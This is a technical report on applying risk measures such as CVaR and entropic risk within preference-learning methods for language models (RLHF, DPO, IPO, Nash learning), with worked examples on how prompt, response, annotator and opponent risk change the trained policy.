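# Risk measures in preference learning: whether to apply them to prompts, responses, annotators or opponents

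## Background: learning from preferences and measuring risk

Preference learning for language models means training a model on people's choices between responses. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one; a training algorithm then makes responses like the chosen one more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of "post-training", which is everything a developer does to a model after the first large-scale training on web text.

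Nearly all of these methods maximise an average over prompts, the model's possible responses, the people who judge them (annotators), and the rival responses in each comparison (opponents). A good average over any of these can still include terrible results. A risk measure also reduces a distribution of outcomes to one number, but gives the bad outcomes extra weight. Mathematicians in finance developed most of the theory. Using a risk measure in preference learning requires first choosing the distribution whose bad outcomes matter. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) divides that question into four parts: prompts, responses, annotators and opponents.

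### From votes to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three phases, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches it in much the same order.

First, a developer fine-tunes a raw language model on good example answers. The result is a policy, which gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The developer freezes one copy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and keeps training another.

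Second, the developer draws two responses from the reference policy for each prompt in some collection and shows the pair to an annotator, who votes for one. The preference probability $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the chance that a judge prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, state explicitly that the randomness comes from which human is drawn. Each human counts as 1 if they prefer $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the average over humans. So $p$ is a pooled preference that does not record who voted which way.

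A reward model then turns votes into scores. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a single number $r(x,y)$ and lets the gap between two numbers fix the odds:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A score gap of 0 means a 50% chance of winning the vote, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. The developer fits $r$ by choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

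Third comes the reinforcement learning proper. The developer adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over responses from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted on, and because without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

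This problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which weights each response by its reference probability times a factor that grows with its reward. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

### Direct methods: DPO and IPO

Rafailov and colleagues saw that the formula also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and since Bradley–Terry uses only gaps between rewards, that term cancels. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), therefore trains the policy straight on recorded pairs. Write $s(y)$ for the log of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ the loss is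 then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Each step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with a larger change when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. The method uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty remains only implicitly, through the reference policy in the loss.

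Azar and colleagues showed that this implicit penalty can fail. Suppose everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$. Bradley–Terry can reproduce a preference probability of 1 only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then gives $y'$ probability zero for any value of $\beta$. Small samples often look unanimous even when the population is not. If the true preference probability is 0.8 and three people vote, all three pick the favourite about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is less affected because, in practice, the fitted reward model does not reach an infinite reward gap.

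Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which drops the reward and maximises a win rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\,[\,p(y \succ y' \mid x)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed distribution of rival responses. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) takes $\mu$ to be the reference policy and interprets IPO as RLHF with the expected win rate against that policy as the reward. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always constrains the policy to some extent. For a recorded pair, the training loss takes the difference $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ from the DPO loss, without the factor $\beta$, and penalises its squared distance from $1/(2\beta)$. For a unanimous pair and $\beta = 0.1$, the winner's odds against the loser rise by a factor of about 150 and no further.

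IPO also makes the role of each distribution easier to see. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) relies on IPO's solution keeping the sampling rule separate from the reference policy. Horwitz and colleagues use a more general version that also splits the sampling rule in two. A pair sampler picks the two responses in each training comparison, and a separate opponent distribution supplies the responses against which each one's win rate is measured.

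### The preference game

In IPO the opponent stays put. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, let it move. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the chance that a random person, on a random prompt, prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Their objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a two-player game in which the two win rates always add up to 1. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival. The equilibrium is also unique when the KL penalty applies to both players. Later algorithms, such as the one in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), start from the same penalised problem.

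Munos and colleagues motivate the game with three responses and three types of annotator. Type 1 always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, type 2 always prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, type 3 always prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$, and each type is indifferent about the remaining pairs. With equal numbers of each type, $y_2$ beats $y_1$, $y_1$ beats $y_3$, and $y_3$ beats $y_2$, each in two votes out of three. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If type 1 is slightly rarer than the others, the fitted reward is slightly higher for $y_1$, and a policy that maximises reward without a penalty always answers $y_1$. If type 1 is slightly more common, the policy always answers $y_2$. The equilibrium policy gives each response about a third of the time, and these proportions change smoothly with the population.

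That result is attractive, but the game still uses only pooled preferences, and its payoff is still an average. If every person had the same cyclic preferences and chose the favored response in each pair two-thirds of the time, the win rates and equilibrium would be the same.

The game and the direct methods are closely related. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces IPO's fixed data with new responses from the policy being trained, so that the policy serves as its own opponent. The paper proves that the minimum of this online loss is the equilibrium of the penalised game.

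### Four ways to sum up a list

Take four equally likely outcomes: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. They could be a model's win rates on four prompts, or with four annotators.

The expectation is the average, 0.65, and the worst case is 0.2. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between them. It averages the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it averages 0.2 and 0.7 to give 0.45. If only part of an outcome falls within that share, CVaR counts only that part. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the share includes all of the 0.2 and three fifths of the 0.7, so CVaR is about 0.39. CVaR equals the expectation at $\alpha = 1$ and, for this list, the worst case at any $\alpha$ up to 0.25.

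Entropic risk has no cut-off. For an outcome $Z$ and a caution parameter $\tau > 0$ it is

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\tau(Z) = -\frac{1}{\tau} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\tau Z}\big].$$

The exponential gives low outcomes more weight in the average, and the logarithm returns the result to the original scale. The list's value is 0.61 at $\tau = 1$, 0.45 at $\tau = 5$ and 0.34 at $\tau = 10$. The value approaches the expectation as $\tau$ shrinks to zero and the worst case as $\tau$ grows.

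All four numbers can also be calculated by letting an adversary shift probability between the outcomes to make their average as low as possible. The measures differ in which shifts the adversary may make.

| Measure | What the adversary may do | Weights on 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | nothing | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.65 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | at most double any weight | 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.45 |
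| Entropic risk, $\tau = 5$ | anything, for a fee | 3%, 4%, 7%, 86% | 0.45 |
| Worst case | anything, free | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.20 |

*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) states that, for CVaR, no outcome's new weight may exceed its old probability divided by $\alpha$. The adversary gives the worst outcome as much weight as this limit allows, then does the same for the next worst, until the weights add up to 1.

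Entropic risk needs more care, because its value is a reweighted average *plus* the fee:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\tau(Z) = \min_{q} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[Z] + \frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \Big\},$$

where $p$ now stands for the original probabilities and $q$ for the adversary's. The best $q$ gives each outcome $z$ a weight proportional to its old probability times $e^{-\tau z}$. In the example the reweighted average is 0.28 and the fee is 0.17, which together make 0.45. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the general form of this result.

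The adversary links risk measures to distributionally robust optimisation, which means training for the worst distribution within a set distance of the observed one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) states a theorem that every coherent risk measure is a worst-case average over some convex set of probability weights, and that every suitable set of weights defines a coherent risk measure. The expectation, CVaR and the worst case all meet the requirements for coherence. Entropic risk fails one of them, since doubling every outcome does not double its value, and this is why it needs a penalty on the adversary's changes to the weights.

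A designer can also replace the penalty with a hard limit on the KL divergence. *Environmental CVA with KL-Robust Wrong-Way Risk* (2026), a finance paper, does this for a list of simulated losses. The weights keep the same exponential form, and $\tau$ is set to the one value at which the KL divergence equals the limit. With the sign flipped for outcomes where higher is better, a limit of 0.84 on the list above reproduces the weights in the table and a worst-case average of 0.28. Smaller limits are easier to interpret. For example, a limit of 0.02 prevents the adversary from changing the probability of any event by more than ten percentage points.

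### One sign convention

From here on, higher is better, so when the raw quantity is a loss, the risk measure is applied to minus the loss. We also assume that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the measure's value, which is true of all four measures in the table.

The minus sign has to go *inside* the risk measure, because negating a payoff does not generally just flip the sign of its risk. Take a fair coin that pays 1 or 0. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0. If the payments are negated, the CVaR is −1, so the two do not cancel. Horwitz and colleagues use this example and state those values for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, but they hold only up to $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the values are 1/3 and −2/3, which still do not cancel.

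Their Definition 1 has a more serious slip, because it mixes two opposite sign conventions. It requires that a risk measure $\mathcal{R}$ never rise when outcomes improve, as is usual in finance, where a higher number means more danger. It also requires $\mathcal{R}(X + c) = \mathcal{R}(X) + c$, which belongs to the convention where a higher number means more value. No measure can satisfy both, since for the constant outcomes 0 and 1 the first rule gives $\mathcal{R}(0) \geq \mathcal{R}(1)$ and the second gives $\mathcal{R}(1) = \mathcal{R}(0) + 1$. The paper's later lemmas define entropic risk and CVaR with higher as better, as this report does, and both satisfy the second rule. An appendix then writes entropic risk with the sign reversed and puts a minus in front to restore it.

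### Four distributions, four hidden failures

Averaging over prompts hides the questions a model handles badly. Horwitz and colleagues trained an IPO model without any risk measure, and on randomly drawn prompts, its win rate on its worst quarter of prompts was only 55.6% of its overall win rate. Averaging over responses hides rare harmful ones, as when a chatbot answers a teenager in crisis well 99 times in 100 and does harm the other time. Averaging over annotators hides disagreement, since a pooled preference of 0.6 can mean that everyone slightly prefers a response, or that 60% of people always choose it and 40% always reject it. Averaging over opponents hides those that a policy usually loses to. Munos and colleagues trained one policy only to beat its starting model. With another language model as judge, it won 94% of comparisons against the starting model but 15% against an RLHF model,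 so its win rate against an even mix of the two would be about 55%.

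## Theory: the four places a risk measure can act

Horwitz and colleagues build a single training loss from the general version of IPO introduced earlier. It contains all four distributions, each at a different point in the formula. A distribution's position determines whether applying a risk measure to it changes the policy training aims for or only the order in which the policy learns.

### The loss, symbol by symbol

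Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ first gets a score, its risk-adjusted win rate:

$$v(y \mid x) = \mathcal{R}^{\mathcal{W}}_{w \mid x}\Big[\, \mathcal{R}^{\mu}_{y'' \sim \mu}\big[\, p(y \succ y'' \mid x, w)\,\big]\Big].$$

Here $w$ is an annotator or a group of annotators, and $p(y \succ y'' \mid x, w)$ is the probability that $w$ prefers $y$ to the opponent $y''$. The inner operator, the opponent risk $\mathcal{R}^{\mu}$, combines $w$'s win rates against different opponents into one number. The outer operator, the annotator risk $\mathcal{R}^{\mathcal{W}}$, then combines these numbers across all $w$. If both operators are plain averages, $v$ is the ordinary pooled win rate.

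The loss compares these scores with the policy. As before, $s(y \mid x)$ is the log of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ from the pair sampler $\rho$, the residual is

$$\epsilon(x,y,y') = s(y \mid x) - s(y' \mid x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\big(v(y \mid x) - v(y' \mid x)\big),$$

and the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R}^{\mathcal{X}}_{x}\Big[\, \mathcal{R}^{\rho}_{(y,y') \mid x}\big[\,\epsilon(x,y,y')^2\,\big]\Big].$$

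Here $\mathcal{R}^{\rho}$ summarises the squared errors over the sampled pairs for one prompt, and $\mathcal{R}^{\mathcal{X}}$ summarises the results over prompts. If all four risk measures are plain averages, this is the general IPO loss.

The two outer measures act on errors, so each needs a minus sign inside and another in front. Horwitz and colleagues leave these signs out of their equation, so with the definition of CVaR in their appendix, it would average the prompts that the model fits *best*. Their implementation notes do warn about the same mistake in another formula, where the wrong sign makes training optimistic about safety categories instead of cautious.

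### What the gradient aims at

Take one prompt with a finite list of possible responses, and let the policy have a free number $\theta_y$ for each, with $\pi(y) \propto e^{\theta_y}$. The normalising constants cancel in $s(y) - s(y')$, which leaves

$$\epsilon(y,y') = d_y - d_{y'}, \qquad d = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}} - \frac{\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{R}}\,\mu}{\beta}.$$

$\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{R}}\,\mu$ is the paper's notation for the list of all the scores $v(y)$. With a plain average over pairs, the loss is the average of $(d_y - d_{y'})^2$. In matrix form this is $d^{\top} \Sigma(\rho)\, d$, where

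$$\Sigma(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{(y,y') \sim \rho}\big[(\mathbf{1}_y - \mathbf{1}_{y'})(\mathbf{1}_y - \mathbf{1}_{y'})^{\top}\big]$$

and $\mathbf{1}_y$ is a vector with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating while holding the opponents fixed gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = 2\,\Sigma(\rho)\Big(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}} - \frac{\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{R}}\,\mu}{\beta}\Big).$$

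The pair sampler appears only in $\Sigma(\rho)$, and the annotators and opponents appear only in the bracket. The gradient is zero when $d$ has the same value for every response, since then all the differences $d_y - d_{y'}$ vanish. Adding a constant to every $\theta_y$ does not change the policy, so the solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{v(y \mid x)/\beta}.$$

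This is the RLHF solution with the risk-adjusted win rate in place of the reward. A different annotator risk or opponent risk changes $v$ and therefore the target policy. A different pair sampler does not. (If the opponents come from the policy itself, $v$ moves during training and the formula becomes an equation that the final policy has to satisfy.)

The pair sampler must link all the responses through some chain of comparisons. Otherwise the gradient can be zero while $d$ differs between two unconnected sets of responses, and the data don't determine how probable one set should be relative to the other. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves a similar result for DPO, where a good response missing from the data gets no signal to raise its probability. Applying a risk measure to the sampled pairs cannot fix this problem, because a pair with probability zero stays at zero.

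### Three responses and two groups

A small example shows how much the two inner positions can differ. A prompt has three responses, A, B and C. Group 1, 60% of annotators, ranks A over C over B. Group 2, the other 40%, ranks B over C over A. Annotators always vote according to their ranking, and a response compared with itself scores 1/2. The opponent is equally likely to be any of the three.

| Response | Pooled, against A | Pooled, against B | Pooled, against C | Pooled average | Group 1 average | Group 2 average |
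|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.433 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A plain average over annotators and opponents picks A, which averages 0.567 to C's 0.5. Worst-case opponent risk on the pooled preferences takes the lowest of the three pooled win rates in each row, which is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for both B and C, so it also picks A. Worst-group annotator risk takes the lower of the two group averages, which is 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C. It picks C, which every annotator ranks second.

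With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy under the plain average chooses A 56% of the time, C 29% and B 15%. Under opponent risk, it chooses A 58% of the time and B and C 21% each. Under annotator risk, it chooses C 93% of the time.

Applying a risk measure to opponents cannot identify the compromise here, because pooling the win rates loses the information that the same 40% of people reject A in both of its contests. The order of operations also matters, because taking the worst group separately for each opponent and then averaging over opponents would give all three responses 1/6.

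The annotator risk in this formula also uses the worst group *for each response separately*, which is group 2 for A and group 1 for B. This is a stricter requirement than having the policy as a whole serve its worst-off group well.

### Why the outer positions can leave the target alone

The risk measure can instead be applied outside the squared error. The target gap between two responses is always a difference between two scores, so a policy with a free parameter for every response to every prompt can make every residual zero. Any of the four measures from the previous section then gives a loss of zero. If any sampled pair has an error, the loss is positive, because a cautious summary of the squared errors is never lower than their average. The best policy is therefore the same with or without the outer risk measure.

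The risk measure changes the speed of learning. When each prompt has its own parameters, its errors shrink at a rate proportional to its weight. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ gives the worst-fitted prompts up to four times their usual weight, so the policy learns them up to four times as fast until other prompts take their place in the tail. Horwitz and colleagues likewise conclude that prompt risk changes which prompts the algorithm prioritizes, and that risk over the pair sampler is only a "sampling knob". *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compares pair samplers by how fast they lead to the same solution.

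Image classifiers show the same pattern. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. When they weighted each digit by the inverse of its frequency, the network had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. They also analysed a simpler model with a squared loss and enough parameters to fit every label exactly. In that model, weighting changed the order of learning, but the weighted and unweighted versions ended with the same outputs.

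The argument only works with a squared loss on targets that scores can reproduce, and DPO does not always meet this condition. If preferences run in a cycle like the one in the previous section, some error always remains, and the weight on each pair affects how that error is spread across the pairs. This fits the finding in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that DPO's best policy generally has no closed form and has to be defined by an equation for a given sampling rule. Horwitz and colleagues' version of DPO avoids the problem by replacing the usual loss with IPO's squared residual.

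### When prompts compete

Outer weights have no effect on the final policy as long as the model can fit one prompt better without fitting another worse. In a real language model, improving the fit on one prompt often worsens it on another, so the weights can affect the policy.

Risk measures over prompts most often lead to different solutions because the prompts share parameters. Suppose one number sets the gap $s(y) - s(y')$ on every prompt, but 90% of prompts need a gap of 1 and 10% need a gap of 3. Minimizing the average squared error gives a gap of 1.2. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ doubles the weight of the rarer prompts and gives 1.4, and minimizing the worst-case error gives 2. With a separate number for each prompt, all three would fit both targets exactly.

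Shared parameters can even reverse a ranking. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO finds the closest available match to the true reward, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The weights matter only if the model cannot represent the true reward exactly, as in their counterexample. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter that raises the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. When most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO correctly learns to put the first above the third, but it also makes the second, which is the best, less likely than before training, and the average reward falls. This happens even with unlimited data and no errors in the labels. The threshold is easy to calculate if DPO's loss is replaced with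 a squared error on the reward gaps. The first two responses are then ranked in the wrong order once the pair made up of the first and third has more than four times the weight of each of the other pairs.

It is hard to say how far a large language model is from an exact fit. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reviews earlier work in which importance weights had no effect on flexible classifiers until researchers added regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from fitting its data fully. Weight decay, early stopping and small adapters count as regularisation here, but IPO's KL penalty does not, because the target policy already includes it. Horwitz and colleagues trained for ten epochs with weight decay and LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and learns small additions to them. Their result about the outer positions therefore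 does not establish what prompt risk would do in their own experiments.

A common penalty budget also makes prompts compete. Lambert notes that much research on RLHF asks how best to spend a "KL budget", a total allowed distance from the starting model. With a fixed $\beta$, giving a prompt more weight multiplies both its win rate and its penalty, and the two effects cancel. With a fixed total budget, the extra weight multiplies only the win rate. If a prompt's usual share is $q_0(x)$ and the risk measure raises it to $q(x)$, the best policy becomes

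$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{q(x)}{q_0(x)} \cdot \frac{v(y \mid x)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever value uses up the budget. Take two equally common prompts whose win rates vary by the same amount, and give them weights of 80% and 20%. The exponent is four times as large for the first. For small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the exponent, so the first prompt uses about sixteen times as much of the budget as the second.

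An averaged safety constraint does the same with harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) starts by requiring every response to be safe, then replaces this with a limit on the expected cost because guaranteeing that all possible responses are safe is too hard. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the result "safety compensation". In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets the constraint even though half its responses are unsafe.

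They also tested the averaged constraint on a model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training did not make it safer. Their alternative counts every negative cost as zero before averaging, so very safe responses can no longer make up for unsafe ones. In the two-response example, the average cost becomes 2.5 and the policy fails the constraint. Training with this alternative reduced the number of unsafe responses.

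### The tail of what?

A developer must choose how to define "worst" as well as which distribution to use, because "the worst prompts" could mean those with the highest training loss or those where users get the worst answers. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses the first meaning, applying CVaR to the losses on individual training examples. When $\alpha$ is close to the size of the smallest group, this CVaR is an upper bound on the worst group's loss, so a developer can limit that loss without labelling the groups. But a low training loss on a group's data does not guarantee that the group gets good answers.

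In the three-response example, the plain average gives a target policy that answers A 56% of the time, even though A is group 2's last choice. A model that matches this policy perfectly has zero loss on the prompt, so a risk measure applied to that loss across prompts will never give the prompt more weight, however unhappy group 2 is.

Prompt risk makes the opposite error when a loss is high because people disagree. IPO's version for recorded votes sets a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$ in favour of each vote's winner, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the votes on a prompt split evenly, the best possible gap is 0, which leaves a squared error of 25 on every vote. The gap and the error are the same on a unanimous prompt about which the model has learned nothing. Prompt risk treats the two prompts alike, although training can reduce the error only on the unanimous one.

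Applying a risk measure to individual votes is worse. If 80% of people prefer $y$, the plain average gives a gap of 3 in its favour. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.4$ raises the minority's weight to one half, so the best gap falls to 0 despite the four-to-one majority. Horwitz and colleagues' loss avoids this particular problem because its targets are win rates, not single votes.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, found the same weakness in medical prediction, where some patients have had less informative tests than others. Training for the group with the highest loss can focus on patients whose outcomes nobody could predict well. They instead use the *excess loss*, which is a group's loss minus an estimate of the lowest loss achievable for that group. The subtraction doesn't change which model minimizes a plain average, since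 it only removes a constant, but it can change which group is worst. On the two prompts above, the excess loss would be 0 for the split one and 25 for the unanimous one. Their full method cut the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods, but it also changed how groups share a model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the excess loss.

Developers can also apply a risk measure directly to payoffs. Horwitz and colleagues describe a version for safety categories that averages the payoff, which is the win rate adjusted for the KL penalties, within each category and then applies entropic risk across categories. In their illustration, 60% of the training data is safe and 20%, 15% and 5% are unsafe at low, medium and high severity. If the average payoffs are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 and $\tau = 5$, the training weights become about 35%, 19%, 24% and 22%, so the most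 severe category counts more than four times as much as before. Here the extra weight does go to the categories where the policy does badly. However, if each prompt belongs to one category and has its own parameters, the ideal policy still does not change, because the best policy for each prompt is the same whatever its weight.

Annotator groups are different, because one response has to serve them all. In the three-response example, suppose a developer maximises the whole policy's payoff for its worst-off group, with a uniform reference policy. The two groups' win rates average 1/2 for every response, so no policy can give the worse-off group more than 1/2. The reference policy already achieves this and incurs no penalty, so training doesn't change it, and each person gets their last choice a third of the time. Applying the risk measure to annotators inside the preference term instead produces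 a policy that chooses C 93% of the time.

Group-robust DPO behaves the same way here. Ramesh and colleagues introduced Group Robust Preference Optimization in 2024. As *FairPO* (2025) explains, it minimises the DPO loss of the worst-off group by giving more weight to groups with higher loss. The two groups in the example disagree about every pair, so lowering one group's loss on a pair raises the other's. The worst-group loss is therefore lowest at the starting policy, whatever that policy is. So neither outer version produces a compromise, although developers could describe all three versions as "robust across annotators".

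### Two meanings of "response distribution"

In the four-part loss, risk over responses means risk over the pair sampler $\rho$. But "response distribution" can also mean the distribution of answers that users receive, $\pi(y \mid x)$. The two can differ, since a pair sampler might include a dangerous answer in half its comparisons while the policy gives that answer once in a thousand conversations, or the reverse.

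None of the four positions in the loss of Horwitz and colleagues applies a risk measure to the policy's own outputs. Their game also averages over these outputs and applies its risk measure only to the opponents that each response meets. This average can hide rare harmful answers, because a policy that mixes excellent answers with terrible ones can have the same average risk-adjusted win rate as one that always gives middling answers.

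From here on, *response risk* means risk over the policy's own outputs. Unlike risk over the pair sampler, it changes the optimal policy even when every prompt has its own parameters. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A nested risk measure gives extra weight to bad continuations after each token, instead of evaluating only the finished response. The paper then rewrites the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of the policy that is best under this measure, which gives a DPO-style formula with an added term for the difference in accumulated risk between the two responses.

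## Theory: choosing the measure, its level and the order of combination

A designer who wants to protect annotators must still choose a risk measure, how cautious to make it, and whether to apply it before or after the measure over opponents. Horwitz and colleagues explicitly leave the choice of measure open. The three-response example is small enough to show the effect of each choice.

### How small a minority can change the answer

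In that example the majority ranks A over C over B, and the minority, whose share $s$ can be anything below one half, ranks B over C over A. Against a randomly drawn opponent, A wins 5/6 of the time with the majority and 1/6 with the minority, while C wins half the time with both. Choosing A over C therefore raises the win rate by 1/3 for the majority and lowers it by 1/3 for the minority, so A always has the highest plain average.

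The worst case compares 1/6 with 1/2 and picks C, however small $s$ is.

Under A, CVaR averages over the worst-served $\alpha$ share, which includes the minority first and then, if $\alpha > s$, some of the majority. In that case, the average is $\tfrac{5}{6} - \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{s}{\alpha}$, which is below C's 1/2 when $\alpha < 2s$.

Entropic risk puts A below C when

$$(1-s)\,e^{-\tau/3} + s\,e^{\tau/3} > 1.$$

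With $u = e^{\tau/3}$ this becomes $(u-1)(su-(1-s)) > 0$, so the choice moves to C when $\tau > 3\ln\frac{1-s}{s}$.

| Measure | Picks C when | $s = 0.4$ | $s = 0.05$ | $s$ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | never | – | – | – |
| CVaR | $\alpha < 2s$ | $\alpha < 0.8$ | $\alpha < 0.1$ | $\alpha < 0.000002$ |
| Entropic risk | $\tau > 3\ln\frac{1-s}{s}$ | $\tau > 1.22$ | $\tau > 8.8$ | $\tau > 41$ |
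| Worst case | always | C | C | C |

The CVaR level $\alpha$ sets the size of the smallest group that CVaR protects, as *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) explains. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that once $\alpha$ is larger than the minority's share, a good CVaR no longer ensures that the minority does well. In the example, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.6$ still picks C when $s = 0.4$, but A's CVaR is 0.39, far above the 0.17 that A gives the minority.

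*DORO* (2021) notes that this kind of training requires knowing only the share of the smallest group. Developers often don't know that share, and *Just Train Twice* treats $\alpha$ as a setting to tune. Tuning $\alpha$ is strange when the risk measure is applied to annotators, because $\alpha$ determines how many people must object before their objection counts.

Entropic risk has no such size built in. Its threshold grows only with the logarithm of the minority's rarity, so a developer who keeps raising $\tau$ gets close to the worst case fairly quickly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a paper on whose preferences to collect, proves a similar result for a family of welfare functions with an exponent $\rho$. When $\rho$ is negative enough, the best allocation is the same whatever positive weights the groups have. With the example's numbers, and ignoring a small constant the paper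 adds to every utility, its bound on $\rho$ is about −2.7 when the smallest weight is 5% and −12.6 when it is one in a million.

Entropic risk gives only a loose lower bound on each group's average. The adversary incurs a penalty of $\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$ for putting all the weight on a group of share $\alpha$, so that group's average can't be lower than the entropic value minus this penalty. For a 5% group and $\tau = 5$, the penalty is 0.6, so the bound guarantees very little when win rates range from 0 to 1.

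### Size against intensity

Suppose that choosing A over C raises the majority's win rate by $g$ and lowers the minority's by the same amount. Under CVaR, the choice still switches to C when $\alpha < 2s$, because multiplying all the stakes by the same number doesn't change which response has the better CVaR. Under entropic risk, it switches when $\tau > \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{1-s}{s}$. At $\tau = 5$, a minority that would lose 0.5 needs a share of 8% to change the choice, while one that would lose 0.1 needs 38%.

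The choice under CVaR depends on how much each group stands to gain or lose, but only through the ratio of the two amounts. If the majority gains $g$ and a minority of share $s$ loses $\ell$, the choice changes when $\alpha < s(1 + \ell/g)$. Under entropic risk, the choice also depends on the absolute size of the loss.

"Intensity" here means how often a group votes against a response, which can be very different from how much the response hurts them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot is trained not to mention it. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

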